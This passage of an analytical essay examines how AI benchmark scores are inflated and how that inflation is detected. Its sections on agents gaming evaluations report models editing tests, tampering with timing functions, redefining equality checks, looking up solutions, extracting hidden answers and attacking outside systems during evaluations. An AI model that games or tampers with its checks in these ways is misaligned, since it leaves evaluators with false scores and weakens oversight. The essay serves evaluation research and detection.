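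The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model mathematics. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead was a real difference in ability, and the older models gained that ability through the extra training. Equal preparation shows that practice could account for the lead, but it does not rule out that the practice taught the models something useful.

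The adjusted and unadjusted scores also suit different users. Someone who will use a model without training it further benefits from any practice it has had, so the unadjusted score is more useful to them. A company that will train the model further on its own material needs to know how good it could become, which the adjusted score estimates better.

The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, although the researchers found similar patterns in 36 chat models and on five harder benchmarks. It doesn't measure how much of the progress since 2024 came from practice.

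Later work has supported the main finding and partly solved the problem that suitable material for the extra training may not exist. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) trained each model on a single example from the benchmark, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, which also served as the final test. Models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, before this training, but the two rankings agreed much more closely afterwards.

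This suggests that unequal familiarity with a test distorts rankings. But two rankings can agree and both be wrong, and a model trained on the test questions themselves may do worse on new ones. The method is therefore better suited to comparing models than to measuring how good any one model is.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A benchmark can reward the wrong behaviour even if nobody chose the training data to suit it. Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations", when they lack the information to answer a question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

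They argue that benchmarks encourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, and 0 by declining. Answering pays if this expression is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and since pt appears on both sides, this simplifies to p > t. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds t. With no penalty, t is 0, and answering pays whenever there is any chance of being right.

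Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

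(Kalai and colleagues give the cost at t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

Under ordinary marking, the model that guesses wins by ten points, although it gave 30 false answers and the other model gave none. Its score of 70 is accurate, but the metric rewards the wrong behaviour. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because developers who keep whichever version of a model scores higher will end up with more guessing.

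Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. On the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts. Some tests measure hallucination specifically, but Kalai and colleagues think these will have little effect as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

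They propose adding the penalty to existing benchmarks and stating in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. Some human exams, including entrance exams in India, already deduct marks for wrong answers.

There are several objections to the argument or the remedy:

- The argument proves that guessing pays, but not how much of the hallucination in real models it causes. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage.
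- Benchmarks are not the only incentive to bluff. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, and a new scoring rule for benchmarks would not change that.
- The right threshold depends on the user. Someone looking for ideas may welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right, while a nurse checking a dose won't. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and argue that even arbitrary thresholds are fair if the instructions state them.
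- A model could learn to admit ignorance only when a question mentions a penalty. Its benchmark score would improve, but people who ask ordinary questions would still get guesses.

I find the last objection the most serious, because the remedy would then be open to the same kind of gaming it is meant to prevent. Evaluators could check for this by also counting wrong answers to questions that don't mention a penalty.

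Some prominent benchmarks have not adopted the proposal. The scores that evaluators published in 2026 for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were still just the share of problems solved. A penalty would make sense for programming tasks, since a faulty repair wastes the reviewer's time. Not all exams for people penalise wrong answers either. The SAT, an American university entrance test, used to deduct marks for them but no longer does.

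### Would the project accept the code?

Evaluators can rarely measure the gap between a score and its goal directly, but METR did so for part of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark runs two sets of tests on each proposed repair, or patch. One set failed before the repair and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. Maintainers of real software projects also want code that is readable and follows the project's conventions.

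METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if someone had submitted them to the project. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, four by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted.

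The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so they were evidently either stricter than the original reviewers or inconsistent. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 35 percentage points higher than their unadjusted acceptance rates and 24 points higher than their adjusted ones. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

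The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 patches. The true rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is substantial even at the low end.

Some patches failed because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but many more patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. The test scores therefore showed a clear improvement, but it was worth much less to a maintainer who wanted finished code.

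METR lists several reasons for caution:

- The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.
- The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches.
- The adjusted gap varied from 18 points for one project to 43 for another.
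- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models might do better.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, but OpenAI found that some of the tests are too strict. When METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, it found acceptable ones for only one of the 27 tasks, and correcting for this barely changed the results.

The study measures M − V, the gap between a correct score and the goal, but does not show how much of it comes from gaming. Nobody had told the models to meet the maintainers' standards, so they could fall short even if no developer had trained them to satisfy the tests. If developers were increasingly training for the tests alone, the gap should grow over time. METR estimated that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. For models that were state of the art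 when released, the difference was only 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no real evidence of a trend.

Other studies also found that passing tests is not enough. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier check on 18 real tasks, found that AI models often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, for example because it lacked tests. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 repairs that five AI coding tools submitted to real projects. The projects accepted many of the repairs but did not use a substantial share, which they either left open or closed. Some of the reasons, such as bad timing, had little to do with quality.

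Acceptance by maintainers is also only a proxy for good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines AI-written changes meant to make programs run faster. More than a third of them also changed the project's tests, but only one in nine included a test of speed or a similar property. When accepted changes did come with tests, the old code usually passed them too, and a test that the old code passes can't show that the change worked. If developers started training models to win maintainers' approval, the acceptance rate could become as misleading as the test score.

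### When practice is a real gain

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend preparing models for tests by comparing it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is more than 2,000 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban such training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to prepare. Developers can likewise argue that practising programming makes a model a better programmer, and that avoiding useful material because it resembles a test would make their models worse.

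This is a good defence of practising the skill that a test is supposed to measure, a weaker defence of practice that helps only with the test's format, and no defence of memorising the answers. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by measuring how far an improvement extends beyond the test. Suppose targeted training raises a model's score by ten points. If the model also gains nine points on new questions in another format, nearly all of the improvement is real. If it gains only one, the other nine points depend on something specific to the test.

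By this standard, most of the newer models' lead on MMLU did not reflect greater knowledge, since it vanished when the format changed. Some of the progress on SWE-bench Verified was real, because METR's maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a comparable check, it is unclear how much of the lead on GSM8K reflects greater ability.

Whether a higher score is a real gain also depends on the goal. A company that builds an app for practising multiple-choice exams would benefit from a model that is seven points better at answering them, while a hospital that wants a model with more medical knowledge might gain nothing. Many benchmarks don't state their goal clearly. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition.

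## How do AI systems game their own tests, and which form is it?

Developers can prepare a model for a test beforehand, but some models also raise their own scores during the test. This became a practical problem when evaluators began testing agents, which can run programs, edit files and sometimes search the web. An agent asked to fix a program may be able to read the tests used to judge its fix, change those tests, or download someone else's fix.

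The distinction between behavioural gaming and measurement manipulation still depends on whether an honest observer who applied the declared rule would get the reported score. But timing no longer helps to tell them apart. A hospital treats its patients first and reports its figures afterwards, whereas an agent with access to the scorer can change how its work will be scored while still doing it.

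### What evaluators call it

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, divide the cases it found into two categories. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a puzzle. In "grader gaming", it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to get a high mark without doing what the task intended. Solution contamination happens during the test, so it can affect even a benchmark too new to have been in the model's training data.

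Evaluators disagree about where cheating begins. METR's definition, given earlier, covers exploited bugs and disallowed strategies. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts shortcuts that go outside the task's scope or break its rules. CAISI's *Background* also counts solutions that break no stated rule, because any solution the evaluator didn't intend can spoil the measurement. It doesn't try to judge what the model understood. A run could therefore count as cheating under CAISI's definition but not under METR's.

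### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Theorists had drawn a similar distinction before agents were capable enough for it to matter much. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, as computed by a reward function. "Reward hacking" means exploiting loopholes to get more reward than the designer intended. Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), divided it into reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. A more accurate reward function can in principle prevent gaming, but preventing tampering may require more secure software and hardware.

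Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study tampering and explicitly exclude gaming. They distinguish an agent that changes the reward function from one that falsifies its input. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. It earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock there.

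Suppose the agent pushes three rocks into the area and no diamonds, which should earn −3. It could still receive +3 in several ways:

- The designer mistakenly wrote a function that gives a point for any object. The function works as written, so this is reward gaming.
- The agent changed the function so that rocks earn points.
- The agent left the function alone but made its camera show three diamonds.

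In the earlier notation, R is +3 and V is −3 in every case. M is +3 when the designer made the mistake, and −3 when the agent changed the function or the picture. Reward gaming is therefore behavioural gaming, and both kinds of tampering are measurement manipulation.

Everitt and colleagues also state that an agent benefits from tampering only if it can cause the change and the change raises its reward. Tampering therefore can't benefit an agent whose actions have no causal path to the scorer, but a causal path alone doesn't show that tampering would help.

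### Four cases

| What happened | Would the declared rule, correctly applied, give the same score? | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrote code to fit the visible tests | Yes, if the rule is "passes the tests" | Behavioural gaming |
| The system changed a test file or the scorer | No | Measurement manipulation |
| The system found the answer online | Only if the rule allows it or doesn't mention it | Depends on the rule |
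| The harness gave the model the answer | No, if the rule requires the system to find it | Faulty measurement, and manipulation if done to raise the score |

**Code that fits the tests.** CAISI found a typical example on SWE-bench Verified. A check inside a program was failing because of overlapping entries, and the task description suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead. The scorer correctly recorded that the tests passed, but the bug remained.

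A cybersecurity test produced a less clear example. GPT-4o's task was to make a server hang by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but it overloaded the server instead. The scorer checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it recorded a success. If the declared rule is only that check, this is behavioural gaming. If the rule also includes the written task, an honest observer would mark the run as a failure, and the recorded success is wrong. "Grader gaming" can therefore fall under either form. Evaluators who want to be able to correct such scores should state in the rule which methods count.

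**Some AI systems change the test or the scorer.** In 2018, Leike and colleagues called the known examples of tampering "somewhat contrived". One was a bug in the video game Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game and so, in theory, set the score directly. Later examples are more ordinary. CAISI quotes METR's January 2025 observation that models were "attempting (often successfully)" to raise their scores by methods such as modifying the tests or the scoring code. In one METR test, o3 interfered with the function that measured time to trick the scorer. The ambulance staff who altered their arrival times did much the same thing, and an independent clock would have exposed the false figure in both cases.

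The SWE-bench Verified scorer restores the original test files before it grades a repair, which breaks the chain that Everitt and colleagues describe. CAISI found that five models edited test files anyway, always without success. The models may not have known that the scorer would restore the files. They may also have learned to edit test files in a training environment where doing so worked.

Some cases fall between fitting a test and changing it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. In one run, GPT-5 redefined equality for a type of object so that objects of that type counted as equal to any text. The test file was intact, and rerunning it would have produced the same pass. This is behavioural gaming if the rule is that the test program reports a pass. If the rule is that two values match,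 GPT-5 fed false information to a sound test, and an independent comparison of the values would show a failure.

Some models have found test answers online. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, where contestants have to find a hidden string called a flag. Walkthroughs of many of these puzzles have been published. CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle by looking it up, and one in which o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed, but o3 twice used it to read a later version of the project in which someone had already fixed the bug.

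A bug-fixing benchmark should measure how well a model repairs bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so a model that passes by looking up an existing fix online appears more capable than it is, even if a customer who only wants the bug fixed might be happy with the result. Looking up the fix is behavioural gaming if the rules allow unrestricted web access, and it produces a false measurement if they forbid looking up solutions.

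The same search can therefore become a different form of gaming when the rule changes. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, lets agents use the open internet. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* announced that a run in which the agent finds the solution online will score zero. If the scorer still passes such a run, that is now an error that a recount can correct.

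An agent may also take an answer from the test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol did this when METR tested it. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR counted such runs as failures, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on that choice.

**A harness can supply the answer** when the developer's software gives the model help that the rule doesn't allow. Terminal-Bench reports that the company QuantFlow uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, Pilot. QuantFlow said this was an accident of how it had adapted its software, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit. A second company, OpenBlock, had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1. Terminal-Bench removed that entry too, and OpenBlock later apologised publicly. The encryption suggests that OpenBlock wanted to hide the solutions, which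 makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

Evaluators can leak answers too. CAISI discovered that one of its own Cybench configuration files contained a flag, and that agents had found it. The resulting scores are wrong whether or not anyone intended the leak. A model that reads an answer its harness put in its instructions hasn't necessarily gamed the test, because it may have had no way to know the answer shouldn't be there.

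### Who altered it doesn't decide the form

Terminal-Bench classifies misconduct by who did it. It calls it "reward hacking" when a model exploits a loophole, and the run loses its points. It calls it "cheating" when a submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent task-specific information, and the submitter loses its place on the leaderboard. This distinction makes sense for deciding penalties, since a company can be held responsible for what it submits.

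The distinction between cheating, where the company's software is to blame, and reward hacking, where the model is, is less useful for deciding how to repair a score. The agent of a third company, ForgeCode, began each task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file. Terminal-Bench lists this under cheating but scored those runs as zero, which was its remedy for reward hacking.

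People and AI systems can both engage in either form:

| | Behaviour changed, then counted correctly | Measurement changed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Bristol Eye Hospital delayed follow-up visits to meet its target | Ambulance staff altered recorded arrival times |
| AI systems | o4-mini disabled a check so that the tests passed | o3 interfered with the clock that timed its program |

OpenBlock belongs in the right-hand column for its stored solutions and for earlier changing the time limits in a submission. Its agent may have done the work honestly, but under conditions the declared rule did not allow.

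### Cheating rates and their denominators

Published cheating rates range from 0.1% to over 90%, partly because researchers counted different things. CAISI counted runs in its old logs that succeeded through cheating. AISI counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) counted tasks that a model could pass without solving them, across five benchmarks for agents that work by typing commands. Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counted the runs that took them. Zhong and colleagues used tasks that no model could pass honestly.

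| Test | What counts as a case | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | A pass from looking up later code | All logs, five models on 498 tasks | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | A pass from code that merely fits the tests | The same logs | 0.2% |
| Cybench | A flag found through an online search | All logs, 11 models on 40 tasks | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | A success that bypassed the intended vulnerability | All logs, several models on 15 tasks | 4.8% |
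| AISI's cyber tests | An attempt to cheat | 475 runs for each of five models | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Five terminal benchmarks | A task that a model can pass without solving it | 1,968 tasks | 16% |
| Tasks with planted shortcuts | A run that took the shortcut | All runs | 57.1% |
| SWE-bench tasks with one false test value | Any pass | 349 tasks, GPT-5 only | 76% |

CAISI's rates are lower bounds, because its search tool may have missed cases. They also average over models that behaved very differently. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini produced all five of the passes that came from fitting the tests. That is 0.2% of the roughly 2,490 logs from five models, but 1% of o4-mini's 498 runs. The 4.8% rate on CVE-Bench reflects the tasks more than the models, since a few of the 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found.

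CAISI thought attempts were much more common than successes. For example, all 14 models whose Cybench logs it checked for guessing had tried to guess a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their runs on certain tasks, but none of the guesses worked. Judging how far to trust a score requires the rate of successful cheating, but attempts matter more when deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, because the next system it works on may be less secure.

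Saxena and colleagues gave models only the task descriptions and had them try to pass each task's checks without doing the work. Of the 1,968 tasks, 323 (16%) proved vulnerable. This figure measures how many tasks models could pass by cheating, but an agent that hasn't been told to find loopholes may never look for them. If an agent tries to cheat in 10% of its runs, regardless of the task, and 16% of tasks have a loophole it can use, at most 1.6% of its runs succeed through cheating. The rate could be higher if the agent tends to cheat on the tasks where cheating works.

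### Differences between models

AISI's analysis, published in July 2026, used a second model to review every run. The rates for individual models come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms that each model had 475 runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
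|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about 2 to 3 points. The true margins are wider because repeated runs on the same task tend to resemble one another. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be chance. The rates are also lower bounds, because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts. The attempts should not have inflated AISI's published capability scores, because staff also check those runs by hand, and AISI knows of no model that has cheated successfully in the results it reports.

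AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that training methods matter as well as ability. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Both studies are too small to establish a general trend, with eight models in one and five in the other. Still, the results suggest that developers can make a more capable model cheat less.

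*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that in 2025 METR found unusually high rates of reward hacking, especially by o3, on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The paper repeats the work on the task that was easiest to exploit, so its rate would overstate the problem on the other tasks. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* separately compares five models and also finds that o3 exploited loopholes far more often than the rest. Another model judged which runs exploited loopholes, so these results depend on its judgement.

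### Tests that no honest answer can pass

In ordinary logs, it can be hard to tell whether a model found a poor solution or deliberately took a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues avoided most of this problem by making tasks that a model can pass only by violating the specification.

The researchers began with SWE-bench Verified and with hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming exercises. A model then altered the tests to make two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected value, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added one that contradicts it, so that the function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The researchers ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the original human fix and on an empty fix, and discarded any task that either could pass. They couldn't do the same check on LiveCodeBench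 because it has no standard solutions. Each version ended up with 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks.

Models had instructions to follow the specification, stop if they found a flawed test, and leave the tests alone, so the ideal score is zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% (three of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

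CAISI found no case in which GPT-5 had fitted its code to the tests on the ordinary version of SWE-bench Verified. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' 76%, because the two studies tested the model under very different conditions. GPT-5 could often pass an ordinary task by doing the work. In Zhong and colleagues' version, doing the work could not produce a pass, and GPT-5 could also see and edit the tests and try again after each failure. The 76% therefore measures what GPT-5 does when honest work cannot pass, and is only weak evidence of how many of its ordinary passes are genuine.

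Models with similar cheating rates also cheated in different ways, which a single rate would have hidden. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, close to GPT-5's 54%. But more than 79% of the Claude models' passes came from changing the tests, which is measurement manipulation. GPT-5 and o3 changed the tests in some runs, but each also used three other methods in more than 14% of its passes. They wrote special cases for the test's inputs, made a function return something different the second time, or altered how their objects compare with others, all of which left the test file intact. Undoing any changes to the tests before scoring worked particularly well against Opus 4.1, but it left the other methods available.

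Some passes may not have been deliberate cheating. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 complied with a test that required an outdated setting, and justified this as a way to keep older programs working. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A few models also passed when they could not see the tests, usually by writing code general enough to accept unexpected inputs. These passes were rare and hardly count as cheating.

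Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

Evaluators sometimes create impossible tasks by accident. AISI misconfigured one of its cyber tests, and the model kept trying to cheat, eventually writing and running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

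### How instructions change the rates

Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All of them forbade changing the tests. The loosest told the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both when the tests were wrong, so a model that passed them was still following part of its instructions. The next version dropped the demand to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of tasks. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. With those instructions, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Scores on the original tasks showed no statistically significant difference between the sets of instructions.

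The same change had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench. Replacing the looser instructions with strict ones lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Models may have cheated partly because the harness gave them no good way to obey. The instructions told them to stop at a flawed test, but the harness kept reporting failures and requiring further turns. When the researchers let models end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Most of GPT-5's cheating in this test therefore depended on its having no way to end the run. Claude Opus 4.1 seldom asked for help when it could, and its rate changed much less.

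Allowing several submissions with feedback had a smaller effect. Across all the models, it raised the average cheating rate on these tasks from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%. More attempts give a model more chances to cheat successfully at least once, just as they give it more chances to succeed under pass@k.

In the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, agents took the planted shortcuts in 57.1% of runs. The shortcuts were in the modelling task itself, not in the scoring software, so using one broke no stated rule. Telling agents to avoid them barely helped. An agent can recognise a test that contradicts its specification, but it may not notice that a pattern in its data is a shortcut, and then it can't act on an instruction to avoid shortcuts.

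## How can each form be detected?

Re-marking a model's answers can show that its score is wrong, but not whether a correct score reflects general ability. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2, a small and long-outdated language model, on public test questions from HELM Lite, a collection of ten tests. In one set-up they trained it on nine of the tests and held out the tenth. GPT-2 reached strong leaderboard scores on some tests without what the paper calls "meaningful generalization". An auditor who re-marked every answer from complete logs would get the same scores.

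New questions would expose GPT-2 quickly, but they can miss selective reporting. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten benchmarks. It scores 80% on three and 50% on the other seven, an average of 59%, and the developer publishes only the three high scores. If someone writes new versions of those three benchmarks, the model will again score about 80%, and every published figure will look sound.

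### Recounting and reconciling

An auditor who suspects measurement manipulation can start by recomputing the score from an item-level log, which lists every attempt and its mark. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the log also include what the scorer saw, its marking instructions and its decision, because marking is a common source of error. Some of the errors the paper lists made scores too low. For example, a scoring bug in METR's tests led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

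Public logs let outsiders check for gaming. SWE-bench publishes logs for its leaderboard entries. When users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a repository's history, others checked the logs to see how much this had affected the results. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the agency also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI allowed it. The benchmark's documentation had not made clear which setting to use.

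A recount can be one-sided. Kirgis and colleagues rechecked τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks. They developed their criteria from tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. Two AI models then judged whether answers deserved a pass, without seeing the recorded result, and the researchers checked the suspect tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. With those tasks removed, agents solved an average of 40.0% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 20.8%.

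These figures imply that agents had solved only 1.6% of the removed tasks that reliably. The search started from failures, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did, and such searches tend to miss tasks that agents pass without solving them correctly. The corrected score is probably nearer the truth than 20.8%, but it may be somewhat too high.

Reconciliation means counting how many runs the evaluator started, finished and reported, and accounting for every difference. Suppose a developer runs 500 tasks three times each. The log lists 1,500 runs started and 1,470 finished, but the published score covers only 1,440. The 30 unfinished runs may have crashed. The 30 finished runs missing from the score are more suspicious, because someone could have seen their results before leaving them out.

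Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) include a check of this kind in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations. In their worked example, they removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that each combination of model and test had the same number of samples. The resulting database had 1,247 transcripts from four models. That total isn't divisible by four, so the models can't all have had the same number of transcripts. The discrepancy is probably harmless, since the example illustrates software and doesn't support a published score.

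Removing incomplete runs can bias a score, for instance if a model tends to run out of time on hard tasks. Reconciliation also can't reveal runs that were never recorded. An auditor might trace those through computing bills or server records, which outsiders seldom see.

### Bunching near a limit

When a target sets a limit, altered records tend to pile up just inside it, as the ambulance times did at eight minutes. An analyst can estimate how many cases someone moved by drawing a smooth line through the counts well away from the limit, then comparing it with the counts nearby. These figures are made up:

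| Minutes to arrive | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 10–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls expected from the smooth line | 110 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Calls recorded | 110 | 100 | 120 | 50 | 70 | 60 |

The 30 extra calls just inside the eight-minute limit match the 30 missing just outside it, which suggests that 30 calls were moved from one side of the limit to the other. If staff had deleted late calls instead, there would be a gap just after the limit but no surplus before it.

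Crews who hurry when they are about to miss the target can produce the same pattern honestly. Rounding can also create peaks, though usually at other whole minutes too. An auditor can therefore use bunching to decide which records to check against an independent clock, but not as proof that anyone altered them. The method also needs many cases near the limit, so an evaluator could apply it to the running times of thousands of AI test runs, but not to a single benchmark score.

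### Outside data and reruns

An auditor who doesn't trust the log can look for data the reporter doesn't control, such as the survey of A&E patients. For an AI model, an independent evaluator can produce such data by rerunning the benchmark under the declared settings.

A lower score on a rerun doesn't prove manipulation, because the rerun may have used a different prompt. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested every model with the same standard prompt. They warned that their scores could be lower than those reported by developers who had used the best prompt for each model.

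For a model that scores about 70% on 500 tasks, reporting the best of five runs adds only about 2.4 points on average. Two runs will often differ by that much by chance, so one rerun can't expose the selection. A consistent gap across several benchmarks is stronger evidence. Chance alone would put the developer's figure above the independent one on all eight of eight benchmarks only once in 256 cases.

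### GSM1k

To detect behavioural gaming, an evaluator can write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by writing a new test called GSM1k.

Human writers saw three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. They used no language models, which might have reproduced familiar questions. Reviewers checked each problem, and a second group solved it without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed these checks and a final audit. The researchers dropped another 170, leaving 1,205, so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

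They also tested whether people could tell the two sets apart. Participants who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. That is too few people to rule out a modest difference in difficulty, but nothing suggests that the new problems were harder.

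Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Scores fell for nearly all versions of some model families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dropped little or not at all. This contrast is better evidence than any single drop, because if the new problems were simply harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should all have lost about as much.

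It is also hard to tell from a drop in score what caused it. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests that some had memorised part of it. But the correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar material, or chosen the version that did best on GSM8K. Even the models whose scores dropped could do some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

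### The remade ImageNet test

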